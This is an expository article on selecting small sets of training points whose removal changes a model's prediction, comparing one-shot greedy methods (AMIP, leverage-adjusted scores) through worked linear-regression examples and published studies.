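# Selecting small sets of training points whose removal changes a model's prediction: greedy and adaptive greedy methods

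## What does it mean for a few training points to drive a prediction?

A model learns to make predictions by generalising from examples, called its training data. Deleting one example and retraining the model usually changes the predictions very little. Occasionally, though, the result depends on a handful of examples out of thousands. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, re-examined a trial of microcredit in Mexico with 16,500 observations and found that removing just one flips the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, discuss a contested finding in economics that rugged terrain hinders development in general but not in Africa. That finding may depend on two small island nations.

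Both cases come from regression, which fits a line or a similar formula to data and is where statisticians have studied this problem longest. For any trained model, we can also ask which small set of training points would have changed a chosen prediction the most if it had been left out of training.

### Removing points and retraining

Training picks the numbers inside a model, its parameters, so that its predictions on the training data come close to the known answers. Write the training points as (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), with x for the inputs and y for the output, and let f(θ, x) be the prediction at x when the parameters are θ. A loss function L turns each error into a penalty, and training looks for the parameters with the lowest average penalty:

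θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ)

For a straight line, θ consists of an intercept and a slope, L is usually the squared error, and θ̂ is the ordinary least-squares fit.

A simple example has five training points, with inputs x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and outputs y = −1, 0, 0, 0, −2. The least-squares line is y = −0.6 − 0.2x. We want a prediction at the test point x = 2/3, where the line gives −0.733. The goal is to raise this number by deleting training points.

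The number under study is called the target function, written φ(θ) because it depends on the data only through the fitted parameters θ. Here it is the prediction at x = 2/3, but it could also be a slope or the probability that a classifier assigns to a label. To lower φ instead of raise it, one can run the same search on −φ.

Take out a set S of training points, train again on the rest, and call the new parameters θ̂₋S. The removal effect of S is the target afterwards minus the target before:

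A(S) = φ(θ̂₋S) − φ(θ̂)

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition. Konrad and Kuschnig subtract in the opposite order, so the same effect has the opposite sign in their work.

In the example, removing just one of the five points, the one at x = 2, changes the fitted line to y = −0.1 + 0.3x. The slope changes from negative to positive, and so does the prediction at the test point, which rises from −0.733 to 0.1. The removal effect is 0.1 − (−0.733) = 0.833.

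The definition assumes that retraining has a definite result. For a fitted line, this holds as long as the remaining points have at least two different inputs, but for larger models it may not hold. Saying that points "drive" a prediction means only that the model would have predicted something different without them. The points don't have to be wrong or look unusual.

### Which points, and how few

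We can pose the search problem in two ways. We can fix the number of points, k, and look for the set with the largest A(S), called the most influential set. Or we can fix the change and look for the smallest set that produces it, such as the fewest deletions that turn a negative prediction positive. In the five-point example, deleting x = 2 solves both problems, because it raises the prediction more than any other single deletion and makes it positive.

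Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, studied the second version for text classifiers. In one test case, the model gave a negative label to a sentence that praised a film for rising above a plot about sex, drugs and show tunes. Deleting one training example reversed the label. That example was a hostile review of another film, which also mentioned sex and drugs but had little else in common with the test sentence. A single deletion was rarely enough, but a few tens were enough for many test points, including some that the model had labelled with high confidence. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the size of the smallest flipping set as a measure of fragility that the predicted probability does not fully capture.

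An answer to the first question for every k also answers the second, because one can increase k from 1 and stop at the first size whose best set reaches the threshold. The reverse does not hold, because a smallest flipping set only has to reach the threshold, and another set of the same size may change the prediction much more.

Authors also differ over what "k points" means. Hu and colleagues allow any set of at most k points, and Broderick and colleagues also cap the set at a given share of the data. Konrad and Kuschnig require exactly k. The two rules would always pick the same set if every further deletion helped, but deleting a point can hurt if it was pulling the prediction in the desired direction.

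Under the at-most rule, the search can remove fewer than k points. It can even remove none, so the best removal effect is never negative and never shrinks as k grows. Under the exact rule, the search must remove exactly k points. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma, 2021), which also compares sets of a fixed size, points out that the best larger set then need not have a larger effect than the best smaller set, and need not contain the smaller set.

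The choice of rule doesn't affect the size of the smallest flipping set, but it can matter to an analyst who tries only one value of k. Under the exact rule, removing a set of 20 points might fail to flip a prediction that removing some set of 12 would have flipped, and the analyst would then be too confident in the result.

### The number of subsets

The obvious method is to try everything: remove a subset, retrain, record A(S), put the points back, and go on to the next. This works for five points. A dataset of 100 points has about 17.3 trillion subsets of size 10, and Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, reckon that checking them at one microsecond each would take roughly 200 days. Going from 10 points to 11 raises that to about four and a half years. (The at-most rule adds all the smaller subsets as well, but for 10 points out of 100 they make up only another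 12 per cent or so.)

A microsecond is also a very optimistic estimate of the time needed to retrain a model. Broderick and colleagues assume one second for a typical econometric analysis. At that speed, leaving out every possible group of 4 observations from a sample of 400 would require more than a billion reruns and over 33 years. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) also concludes that direct checking is intractable even for simple models and moderate amounts of data.

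Because there are so many possible sets of training points to remove, nearly all practical work relies on shortcuts that use a few quantities an analyst can get from the original fit. The number of sets does not by itself prove the problem hard, since a clever method might find the best set without checking the others.

### Residual, leverage and curvature

The residual is the part of a training output that the model misses, the observed value minus the fitted one:

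rᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ

Deleting a point with a residual of zero does not move the line, because the point already lies on it. A point with a large residual is far from the line, but how much deleting it moves the line also depends on where the point is.

This is where leverage comes in. For a line with an intercept, and with x̄ for the mean input, the leverage of point i is

hᵢᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σₖ (xₖ − x̄)²

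Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) explains the idea using the fact that a least-squares line always passes through the point of averages. An output observed at the mean input can shift the line up or down slightly but cannot change its slope. The farther a point's input is from the mean, the more the point can tilt the line. Leverage depends only on the inputs, so replacing the outputs with unrelated data, as the lecture suggests, leaves every point's leverage unchanged.

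Welsch and Kuh (1977) show in *Linear Regression Diagnostics* that each point's leverage lies between 0 and 1 and that the leverages add up to the number of coefficients, which is two for a line. If a point has a leverage of 1, the line passes exactly through it, whatever its output is.

The full fit of the example looks like this:

| x | y | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
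| −2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.6 |

Welsch and Kuh suggest looking more closely at any point with more than twice the average leverage. The average here is 0.4, and no point has leverage above 0.8, so the rule selects none of them, even though the point at x = 2 determines the sign of the prediction. Five points are a very small sample for a rule of thumb, but leverage is also an incomplete measure of influence because it doesn't account for the residual or the particular prediction.

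Cross-leverage is the same quantity for a pair of points:

hᵢⱼ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σₖ (xₖ − x̄)²

Cross-leverage measures how much the fitted value at xᵢ changes when the output at xⱼ rises by one unit. Points on the same side of the mean have positive cross-leverage. Points far from the mean on opposite sides have negative cross-leverage, because raising the output at one end tilts the line and lowers the other end. The points at x = −2 and x = 2 have a cross-leverage of −0.2.

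The test point can take one of the two places in this formula, and then a single removal no longer needs a refit. If t stands for the test point, the exact effect of deleting point i is

A({i}) = −hₜᵢ rᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ)

Hu and colleagues trace the underlying result to work by Beckman and Trussell in 1974 and by Cook in 1977. For the point at x = 2, the cross-leverage with the test point is 1/5 + (2/3 × 2)/10 = 1/3, the residual is −1 and the leverage is 0.6. The formula gives (1/3)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.833, which matches the refit. Dividing by 0.4 makes the effect two and a half times as large as the product of the residual and cross-leverage. The effect is larger because deleting the point reduces the sum of squared distances from the mean input from 10 to 5, so the remaining points constrain the slope less.

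Most models have no such tidy formula, and for them the Hessian describes how firmly the data hold the parameters. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at the fitted parameters:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇²L(f(θ̂, xᵢ), yᵢ)

This matrix records how steeply the loss climbs as the parameters move away from their best values. Deleting a point barely shifts the parameters in a direction where the loss climbs steeply, but even a small disturbance moves them far in a direction where the loss is nearly flat. With squared error in the five-point example, the curvature is 2 for the intercept and 4 for the slope. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe the inverse of this matrix as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to a removal. Their derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which is true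 of a straight-line fit but generally not of a neural network.

### From regression diagnostics to machine learning

By the mid-1970s, an analyst who suspected a data point could check its residual and a variance that depends on its leverage, but had no agreed way to weigh the two together. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) combined them in one measure, now called Cook's distance, of how far the estimated coefficients move when the point is deleted, relative to their statistical uncertainty. In the paper's example, employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the year 1956 had the largest residual once scaled by its standard error, but deleting 1951 moved the coefficients furthest. Neither of the older measures would have singled out 1951. The paper also gives a version for the predicted value at a chosen input, which, apart from squaring and scaling, is the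 removal effect of one point on one prediction.

Deleting points one at a time can miss an influential group. If several unusual points lie close together, removing one may change very little while removing all of them changes a great deal. Welsch and Kuh noticed this problem in the same year. They suggested removing the worst point, recomputing the diagnostics and then removing the next worst, but warned that this does not fully solve the problem. In 1980 they and David Belsley published a book on regression diagnostics. According to Kuschnig and colleagues, the book defined influential observations as those whose omission, alone or as a set, has a large impact compared with omitting most others, and it outlined adaptive search algorithms without exploring them in detail. A lot of later work focused instead on robust estimation, which limits the damage that extreme points can do but does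 not try to find the worst set.

Machine learning took up the question through Koh and Liang, who asked what a model would have predicted without a given training point. They revived the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that estimates the answer without retraining. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, they compared its estimates for 500 training points with the results of actually deleting each point and training again, and the two agreed closely. Their counterfactual concerned one point at a time. Broderick and colleagues then extended the approach to sets, with economists in mind, and others followed with their own vocabulary. The main names, which overlap a good deal, are these:

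| Name | Used by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential subset selection (MISS) | Hu and colleagues | Finding the set of at most k points with the largest removal effect |
| Most influential set | Broderick and colleagues; Konrad and Kuschnig | The set itself, of at most a given share of the data for the former and exactly k points for the latter |
| Maximum influence perturbation | Broderick and colleagues | The size of the change that the most influential set causes |
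| Maximally perturbing set | Kuschnig and colleagues | The set of a fixed size that causes the largest change |
| Worst-case data dropping | *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* | Deleting the small fraction of the data that does most to change a conclusion |
| Perturbation-inducing proportion | Broderick and colleagues | The smallest share of the data whose removal causes a given change |
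| Minimal perturbing set | Kuschnig and colleagues | The smallest set whose removal causes a given change |

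## How does one-shot greedy selection score and pick points?

One-shot greedy selection scores every training point using only the model fitted to the full data. Each score estimates how much the target function would rise if that one point were removed. The method then selects the k points with the highest positive scores, without retraining the model for any candidate set.

### From a weight to a score

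A deletion is all or nothing, so there is no rate of change to calculate. Broderick and colleagues get around this by attaching a weight wᵢ to each point's loss:

θ̂(w) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ L(f(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ)

Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary fit, and setting wᵢ to 0 deletes point i. With wᵢ between 0 and 1, the point counts partially. The fitted parameters change smoothly as a weight decreases from 1, and we can compute their initial rate of change without refitting the model.

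At the minimum, the gradient of the weighted loss is zero:

Σⱼ wⱼ ∇L(f(θ̂(w), xⱼ), yⱼ) = 0

This holds for any weights, so the sum stays at zero as wᵢ changes. Changing wᵢ alters the sum in two ways. It changes how much point i's own gradient counts, and it moves the parameters, which changes the gradients of all the points. Write gᵢ for the gradient of point i's loss at the full fit, and H for the Hessian. The two changes have to cancel:

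gᵢ + nH (dθ̂/dwᵢ) = 0, so dθ̂/dwᵢ = −(1/n) H⁻¹ gᵢ

This step requires H to have an inverse, which it lacks if the loss is completely flat in some direction.

The chain rule then carries the result over to the target function. Multiplying by ∇φ(θ̂), the gradient of the target with respect to the parameters, gives the rate at which φ changes per unit of weight. Deleting the point lowers its weight by one full unit, so the last step extends that rate in a straight line from weight 1 to weight 0:

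vᵢ = (1/n) ∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

This is the influence score. (Broderick and colleagues use the name for the derivative itself, which has the opposite sign, so they look for the most negative values.)

In the five-point example, ∇φ is (1, 2/3), with the intercept first, and the Hessian is diagonal, with curvatures 2 and 4. The training point at x = 2 has gradient (2, 4). Dividing by the curvatures gives (1, 1), so the score is (1/5)(1 + 2/3) = 0.333.

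The exact effect of deleting that point is 0.833, so the score is much too low. The error comes from assuming that the prediction changes in a straight line as the point's weight falls. Halving the weight raises the prediction by 0.238, not the 0.167 that a straight line gives, and the prediction rises faster as the weight approaches zero.

### Why the search becomes a sort

The same extrapolation works for a set. If several weights fall from 1 to 0 together, the first-order estimate of the removal effect is the sum of the members' scores:

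A(S) ≈ Σ vᵢ, summed over the points i in S

Under this estimate, a point contributes the same amount regardless of which other points are in the set. The best set of at most k points is therefore the k points with the highest scores, leaving out any whose scores are not positive. Finding it requires only sorting the points by score, rather than searching over trillions of subsets.

Broderick and colleagues call the sum of the chosen scores the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP), and AMIP is now also the name of the method. Their R package is called zaminfluence, short for "Z-estimator approximate maximum influence", and Hu and colleagues use that name for the algorithm.

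AMIP fits the model once, computes a score for each of the n points and sorts the scores. Every score involves the Hessian, but the analyst solves only one linear system to get H⁻¹∇φ(θ̂), and each score then takes only a dot product with gᵢ. For the Mexican microcredit trial, zaminfluence computes all the households' scores in a fraction of a second.

The scores of all the training points add up to zero, because the gradients gᵢ sum to zero at the fit. The estimated effect of deleting the whole dataset is therefore zero. This extreme case illustrates that the estimate extrapolates from the full data and becomes less reliable as more points are removed.

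### Which models and targets it covers

The derivation requires only that the parameters solve a smooth system of equations summed over the training points, which makes them a Z-estimator. Least squares, logistic regression and other models fit by maximum likelihood meet this requirement, as do several methods from economics, including instrumental variables. Instrumental variables does not minimise a loss of the usual kind, so the terms of its own equations replace gᵢ. Decision trees don't meet the requirement, because their splits jump as the weights change.

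The target φ can be any smooth function of the parameters. Besides predictions and coefficients, Broderick and colleagues handle statistical significance. To find out whether a few deletions could make a positive, significant coefficient insignificant, an analyst can set φ to minus the lower end of the coefficient's 95 per cent confidence interval and look for deletions that raise φ to zero. The interval's width depends on the weights directly as well as through the parameters, so the chain rule gives a second term.

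A linear estimate can also take a value that is impossible for the real quantity. For example, the first-order estimate of a variance can be negative. Extrapolating the logarithm of the variance helps, but not always enough. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* cites a case from the microcredit work of Broderick and colleagues in which AMIP predicted a positive effect on a variance parameter and the refit gave a negative one.

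One-shot greedy selection fails completely for some targets. Hu and colleagues name two, the training loss and the squared distance between the new parameters and the old ones. The original fit minimises both, so ∇φ(θ̂) is zero. The first-order score measures only the slope at θ̂, so every point scores zero on any dataset. Cook's distance is a squared distance of this kind, so it fails as a target too. Deleting a point can still change these targets a lot. In the example, deleting x = 2 raises the squared error, summed over all five original points, from 2.8 to 6.55.

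### Correcting for leverage

In linear regression the influence score of point i for a prediction at t reduces to

vᵢ = −hₜᵢ rᵢ

This is the exact formula for a single deletion, except that it omits the division by 1 − hᵢᵢ. The division is missing because the derivation keeps the Hessian at its full-data value, whereas deleting a point also removes that point's contribution to the curvature.

Dividing each score by 1 − hᵢᵢ before sorting fixes this by making the scores exact leave-one-out effects. The rest of the procedure stays the same. Hu and colleagues call this leverage-adjusted greedy selection, while *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* calls it Additive One-Exact. When the target is a regression coefficient, the adjusted score is, up to its sign, a standard diagnostic called DFBETA. Kuschnig and colleagues trace DFBETA to the 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch.

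For the five points, the two kinds of score are:

| x | Cross-leverage with test point | Leverage | Influence score | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.067 | 0.6 | 0.053 | 0.133 |
| −1 | 0.133 | 0.3 | −0.053 | −0.076 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.2 | −0.120 | −0.150 |
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.3 | −0.213 | −0.305 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.833 |

Only the two end points have positive scores, so with k = 2 both versions select x = −2 and x = 2, even though removing the pair raises the prediction less than removing x = 2 alone. The estimate for the pair is 0.387 with the plain scores and 0.967 with the adjusted ones. With k = 3, the selection stays the same under the at-most rule because no other point has a positive score.

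The adjustment can change the order of the points, although it doesn't here. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* gives an extreme example with 1,000 points scattered around a line of slope −1 and one more point at x = y = 1,000,000. That single point pulls the fitted slope to nearly +1, and the line passes so close to it that its residual and influence score are almost zero. AMIP therefore picks an ordinary point and predicts that removing it will leave the slope positive, which refitting confirms. The adjusted score identifies the outlier because it divides by 1 minus the leverage. The outlier's leverage is almost 1, so the division recovers the large effect of removing it.

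An analyst who plotted the data would also notice that point immediately, and most outliers are less extreme. In the same paper's data on saltmarsh sparrows, removing one bird out of 130 flips the sign of a coefficient, and both versions find that bird.

The adjustment hardly matters when every point's leverage is tiny. In the Mexican microcredit trial, the model only compares a treatment group with a control group, so a household's leverage is one divided by the size of its group. The decisive household's score predicted that removing it would change the estimated effect by 4.95, and refitting without it changed the estimate by that amount, from −4.55 to 0.4.

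For least squares, the adjustment adds almost no computing time. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 inputs, *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* reports 0.03 seconds for AMIP and 0.05 seconds for the adjusted version on a personal computer. Most other models have no exact shortcut, so computing all the leave-one-out effects requires retraining the model n times.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a cheaper substitute. Their score recomputes the Hessian without the point and then takes a single Newton step, which means jumping to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the remaining loss. In logistic regression this again amounts to dividing the influence score by 1 − hᵢ, with a leverage that also depends on the predicted probability p̂ᵢ:

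hᵢ = p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) xᵢᵀ (nH)⁻¹ xᵢ

The result is no longer exact, because the curvature of the logistic loss changes as the parameters move. Each point still gets one number, so sorting works as before.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested both scores on image, text and audio classification, using logistic regression on word counts or features from fixed models. They removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data and retrained the model. The plain scores typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled ones came close to it. The difference between the two scores was large when the model had about as many features as training examples, and it shrank when examples were plentiful or when a strong penalty kept the parameters small. These tests used random sets and clusters of similar points. A search for the most influential set looks for extreme points, so the rescaled scores may be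 less accurate for the sets it selects.

Better single-point scores also cannot make the estimate for a set exact. Konrad and Kuschnig give an exact formula for the simplest regression, a line through the origin with the slope as the target. With the sign arranged so that a positive value means an increase, it is

A(S) = −(Σ xᵢrᵢ over the points in S) / (Σ xᵢ² over the points that remain)

Adding up plain scores gives the right numerator but divides by the sum of squares over all the points instead of only those that remain after removal. If every input is either 1 or −1, the true denominator is the same for all sets of k points, so the k points with the highest scores form the best set of exactly k. When inputs differ in magnitude, the effect also depends on how much curvature the removed points take away in total.

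### Estimating the smallest set that flips a result

The sorted list can also be used to estimate the fewest deletions that produce a given change, which is the other version of the search problem. The analyst adds scores from the top of the list until the total passes the required change, then counts the points used. If the positive scores run out first, Broderick and colleagues report "NA". They caution that this does not prove that no deletions could change the result. It means only that no deletions produce the required change under the linear approximation, which is unreliable for large sets.

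Even this cautious reading can mislead in a very small dataset. In the five-point example, the prediction has to rise by 0.733 to reach zero. The positive influence scores add up to only 0.387, so AMIP returns NA, even though deleting x = 2 is enough. The adjusted scores correctly give an answer of one point, because a single score of 0.833 exceeds the required 0.733.

The analyst can check the selected points by deleting them, refitting the model once, and seeing whether the result changes. If it does, the result is fragile, even if the scores were rough, because deleting these points was enough to change it. If it doesn't, deleting some other set of the same size might still change it.

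Broderick and colleagues ran this check on a study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, in Oregon. For each of seven health outcomes, estimated in two ways, they used the scores to choose a set of people whose removal should reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Each set contained between 0.3 and 1.2 per cent of the sample, and the sign reversed in all 14 refits. The new estimates were only just past zero, so the changes predicted from the scores were close to the actual changes. They also prove that the approximation error shrinks faster than their bound on the effect of deletion as the deleted share gets smaller, but they don't expect the constants in the proof to be useful in practice.

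Kuschnig and colleagues refit the model several times, removing a different number of points from the top of the sorted list each time. Their algorithm first removes the top half of the candidates. If that flips the result, it tries fewer points, and if not, it tries more, halving the range each time. The number of refits grows only with the logarithm of the longest list considered, and each refit gives the exact effect of removing that set. But the search assumes that removing more points from the list always increases the effect. Suppose the goal in the five-point example is a positive prediction, and up to four points can be removed. The search starts with two, gets a prediction of exactly zero, and moves on to larger sets, so it never tries the single deletion that works.

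## Why can the points that matter most singly make a weak set?

In the five-point example, one-shot greedy selection removes both end points and raises the prediction by 0.733, less than the 0.833 from removing x = 2 alone.

One-shot selection can go wrong in two ways. A point's score may be inaccurate, so a less important point outranks a more important one. Even if every score is exact, the effect of removing several points together usually differs from the sum of their separate effects. The leverage adjustment fixes only the inaccurate scores.

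### Scores that are too low for extreme points

In linear regression, a point's influence score understates the exact effect of removing it by a factor of 1/(1 − hᵢᵢ), where hᵢᵢ is the point's leverage. This factor is about 1.01 at a leverage of 0.01 and 100 at a leverage of 0.99.

If all points had the same leverage, every score would be too low by the same factor and the ranking would still be right. Unequal leverage can reverse the ranking. Suppose one point has leverage 0.3 and a score of 0.30, and another has leverage 0.6 and a score of 0.20. The exact effects of removing each point are 0.43 and 0.50, so the point with the lower score has the larger effect.

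Hu and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur in very simple data. In their set-up, all points but two lie exactly on a line, and the two exceptions lie off it by amounts in the ratio 1 to p. The test input is an average of the two exceptional inputs, weighted in the same ratio. If the two exceptions have different leverages, for some value of p the point with the highest influence score is not the point with the largest effect. To prove this, they vary p until the ratio of the two scores falls in the range where leverage reverses the order. The proof does not establish how often real data come close to such a case.

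The five-point example belongs to this family. Its three middle points lie on the line y = 0, the end points lie 1 and 2 units below it, and the test input is (−2 + 2 × 2)/3 = 2/3. But its two end points have equal leverage, so the influence scores rank them correctly.

The error is most severe for extreme outliers. In one dataset of 1,001 points, for example, AMIP misses the point at x = y = 1,000,000.

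A line through the origin shows why the outlier's score is so small. Put the outlier at (λ, cλ), write B for the sum of xᵢ² over the other points, and write β for the slope they would have without it. As λ grows, the outlier pulls the line closer to itself, and its residual shrinks to about B(c − β)/λ. The sum of squared inputs grows too, so each unit of residual at the outlier moves the slope by only about 1/λ. The score is the product of the two, and its size is about

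B |c − β| / λ²

The influence score ignores the factor 1 − h, which is about B/λ². Dividing the score by this factor gives the full change in slope, |c − β|. If c = 1, β = −1, B is near 1,000 and λ is one million, the score is about two billionths, while the actual change is 2.

A point with a tiny score can still rank first if all the other scores are smaller. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* finds that this happens in the same dataset when the line has no intercept. AMIP then picks the outlier, although it still predicts no change of sign. With an intercept, the outlier also pulls the mean input far away from the ordinary points, so their scores shrink only in proportion to 1/λ and some end up above the outlier's. The paper proves a related result for regressions with several coefficients. As an outlier moves away, its score falls to zero, while the score of another point approaches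 a limit that is usually not zero. In 15,000 simulated datasets, that limit was never zero.

An attacker could exploit this weakness by planting harmful training examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe a simple class of these data-poisoning attacks that would fool a detector using plain influence scores but not one using their rescaled scores.

### The exact effect of removing a set

Even exact single-point effects leave out how the removed points interact. For linear regression, Hu and colleagues give a formula that includes these interactions. In the notation used so far, it is

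A(S) = −hₜₛ (I − Hₛ)⁻¹ rₛ

Here rₛ is the column of residuals of the removed points, and hₜₛ is the row of their cross-leverages with the test point. Hₛ is the matrix with the removed points' leverages on the diagonal and their cross-leverages with one another elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. For a single point, the formula reduces to −hₜᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢᵢ), as before.

Konrad and Kuschnig derive an equivalent form by subtracting the removed points' contribution from the equations that define the full fit. Their version also covers ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients.

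The product (I − Hₛ)⁻¹rₛ contains the removed points' residuals from the line fitted without them. In the five-point example, removing both ends leaves three points on y = 0, so the removed points' residuals from that line are −1 at x = −2 and −2 at x = 2. Their cross-leverages with the test point are 1/15 and 1/3, and the effect is 1/15 + 2/3 = 0.733.

Deleting each end point separately gives larger residuals from the new line than deleting both, −2 for x = −2 and −2.5 for x = 2, because the remaining end point tilts the line away from the deleted one. Adding the two separate effects therefore gives 0.967, which overestimates the effect of deleting both.

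The inverse matrix can also be written as a series:

(I − Hₛ)⁻¹ = I + Hₛ + Hₛ² + Hₛ³ + …

Influence scores keep only the first term, I, and therefore use the residuals from the original line. Some search methods also keep the second term. Hu and colleagues show that each further term matches one more order in the Taylor expansion that produced the scores. For the two end points, one term gives 0.387, two terms give 0.552 and three give 0.627, and the sum approaches 0.733. Leverage-adjusted selection instead keeps the leverages in Hₛ but replaces all the cross-leverages with zeros.

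For two points, i and j, the formula becomes

A({i, j}) = [(1 − hᵢᵢ)(1 − hⱼⱼ)(A({i}) + A({j})) − hᵢⱼ(hₜᵢrⱼ + hₜⱼrᵢ)] / [(1 − hᵢᵢ)(1 − hⱼⱼ) − hᵢⱼ²]

If the cross-leverage hᵢⱼ is zero, the formula reduces to A({i}) + A({j}), so adding the separate effects is correct. Otherwise, subtracting hᵢⱼ² in the denominator makes the whole fraction larger, which produces amplification. The term with hᵢⱼ in the numerator can add to the separate effects or offset them, and a strong enough offset produces cancellation.

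Both effects occur for the two end points. Their cross-leverage of −0.2 lowers the denominator from 0.16 to 0.12, which alone would raise the total by a third. But the extra term reduces the numerator from 0.155 to 0.088, so the total is 0.088/0.12 = 0.733.

### Amplification: weak points that are strong together

Amplification is easiest to see with identical points. If a dataset contains c copies of a point and each copy has leverage h, Hu and colleagues show that

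effect of removing all c copies = c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) × effect of removing one copy

With two copies and h = 0.4, the factor is 2 × 0.6/0.2 = 6, whereas adding the separate effects would give 2. At h = 0.49 the factor is 51, and it grows without limit as h approaches one half.

Deleting one copy moves the line little because the other still holds it in place, so both must be deleted to move it much. This is an example of masking, in which a point looks unimportant alone because other points hide its effect. A tight cluster of points behaves in much the same way, even if they are not exact copies.

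Masking can cause a method that ranks points by their exact single effects to choose a weaker set. Suppose the data contain one pair of copies, each with leverage 0.1 and a single effect of 0.2, and another pair, each with leverage 0.4 and a single effect of 0.1. One-shot selection with k = 2 takes the first pair, whose joint effect is 0.45, even though the second pair's joint effect is 0.6.

Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen in the same family of data as before, now with c copies of each of the two exceptional points. If the two points have different leverages, then for some p leverage-adjusted selection fails to find the best set of at most c points. It picks copies of the point with the larger single effect, but the copies of the higher-leverage point have a larger joint effect.

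For a line through the origin, Konrad and Kuschnig show how much each point adds to a set that already has some members. With the slope as the target, write the set's effect as W/G, where W is −Σxᵢrᵢ over the removed points and G is the sum of xᵢ² over the points that remain. Removing one more point i, with wᵢ = −xᵢrᵢ and cᵢ = xᵢ², changes the effect by

(wᵢG + cᵢW) / (G(G − cᵢ))

The first part of the numerator reflects the point's own residual. The second part depends on W, which comes entirely from points already removed. A point lying exactly on the original line has wᵢ = 0, so deleting it alone has no effect. But if W is positive, deleting it along with the earlier points raises the slope further, because fewer points remain to offset the change.

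High leverage makes strong interactions possible. The cross-leverage of two points is at most the square root of the product of their leverages, so the effects of removing two points with tiny leverages nearly add. Larger sets can be far from additive even when each point has low leverage. For example, removing a hundred copies of a point, each with a leverage of 0.009, has nearly ten times the sum of their separate effects, because together they supply most of the information about one direction of the fit.

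### Small groups that hold up a slope

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* tests whether such problems arise without carefully chosen error ratios and test points. It constructs three noisy datasets in which deleting less than 1 per cent of the points reverses the sign of a slope. One contains the single outlier described above, and the other two each contain a small group of distant points. A method fails if refitting without the points it selects leaves the sign unchanged.

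One of these two illustrates Simpson's paradox, in which the trend within each subgroup is opposite to the trend in the combined data. A thousand points scatter around the line y = −x, with inputs close to zero. Another ten scatter around y = −x + 40, with inputs close to 25. Both groups slope downwards, but the second lies far to the right and higher, so a line fitted to all the data slopes upwards.

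In the other dataset, most of the data is poorly conditioned, meaning it barely determines the slope on its own. A thousand points have inputs very close to zero and outputs that are pure noise with variance 1. Ten more points lie near x = −1 and y = −9, and they alone make the overall slope steeply positive. The paper adapts this layout from an adversarial example by Moitra and Rohatgi, in which deleting the small group left the slope undefined.

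| Layout | Points to delete | Slope on all the data | Slope without those points | Refit after AMIP's choice | Refit after leverage-adjusted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outlier | 1 of 1,001 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0.999 | −1.000 |
| Simpson's paradox | 10 of 1,010 | 0.586 | −0.990 | 0.279 | 0.279 |
| Poor conditioning | 10 of 1,010 | 8.452 | −1.049 | 5.376 | 5.376 |

The leverage adjustment works for the single outlier but fails in both cases with ten distant points. In the Simpson's paradox data, AMIP and the adjusted method each choose eight of the ten distant points and two ordinary ones. The two remaining distant points are enough to keep the slope positive. Both methods probably miss them because noise put these points close to the overall line or below it, which gives them low or negative scores.

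The predicted changes are also much too small. AMIP predicts that its ten deletions will lower the slope by 0.12, but refitting shows a drop of 0.31. Deleting the right ten would have lowered it by 1.58. An analyst who relied on AMIP would conclude that no deletion of 1 per cent of the data could reverse the result, and refitting without the suggested points would seem to confirm this.

The paper also tests methods that use a mathematical optimiser to search for the set. NetApprox succeeds on all three datasets, while FH-Gurobi fails on all three unless it starts from the solution to an easier version of the problem. Rescoring after each deletion finds the ten distant points in both group layouts.

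In the poor-conditioning case, the inputs of the thousand ordinary points vary so little that the standard error of their slope is about 1, so the fitted slope of −1.049 is not clearly different from zero. Deleting the ten points reverses the sign, but the remaining data give little reason to believe the slope is negative. The deletion shows that almost all the evidence for a positive slope came from those ten points.

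The paper also proves that the exact effects of removing single points can completely fail to reveal the effect of removing a pair. For example, the data used to fit a line through the origin might include two points at the same distant input λ, with outputs λ and λ + c. As λ grows, the sum of their separate effects on the slope tends to zero, because either point alone keeps the slope near 1. But the effect of removing both tends to the difference between 1 and the slope of the remaining data, which can be large.

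### Cancellation: a useful deletion that becomes harmful

Cancellation occurs when deleting a point helps on its own but does harm when other points are deleted too. Deleting x = −2 from the full five-point data raises the prediction at 2/3 by 0.133, but deleting it after x = 2 has been deleted lowers the prediction by 0.1.

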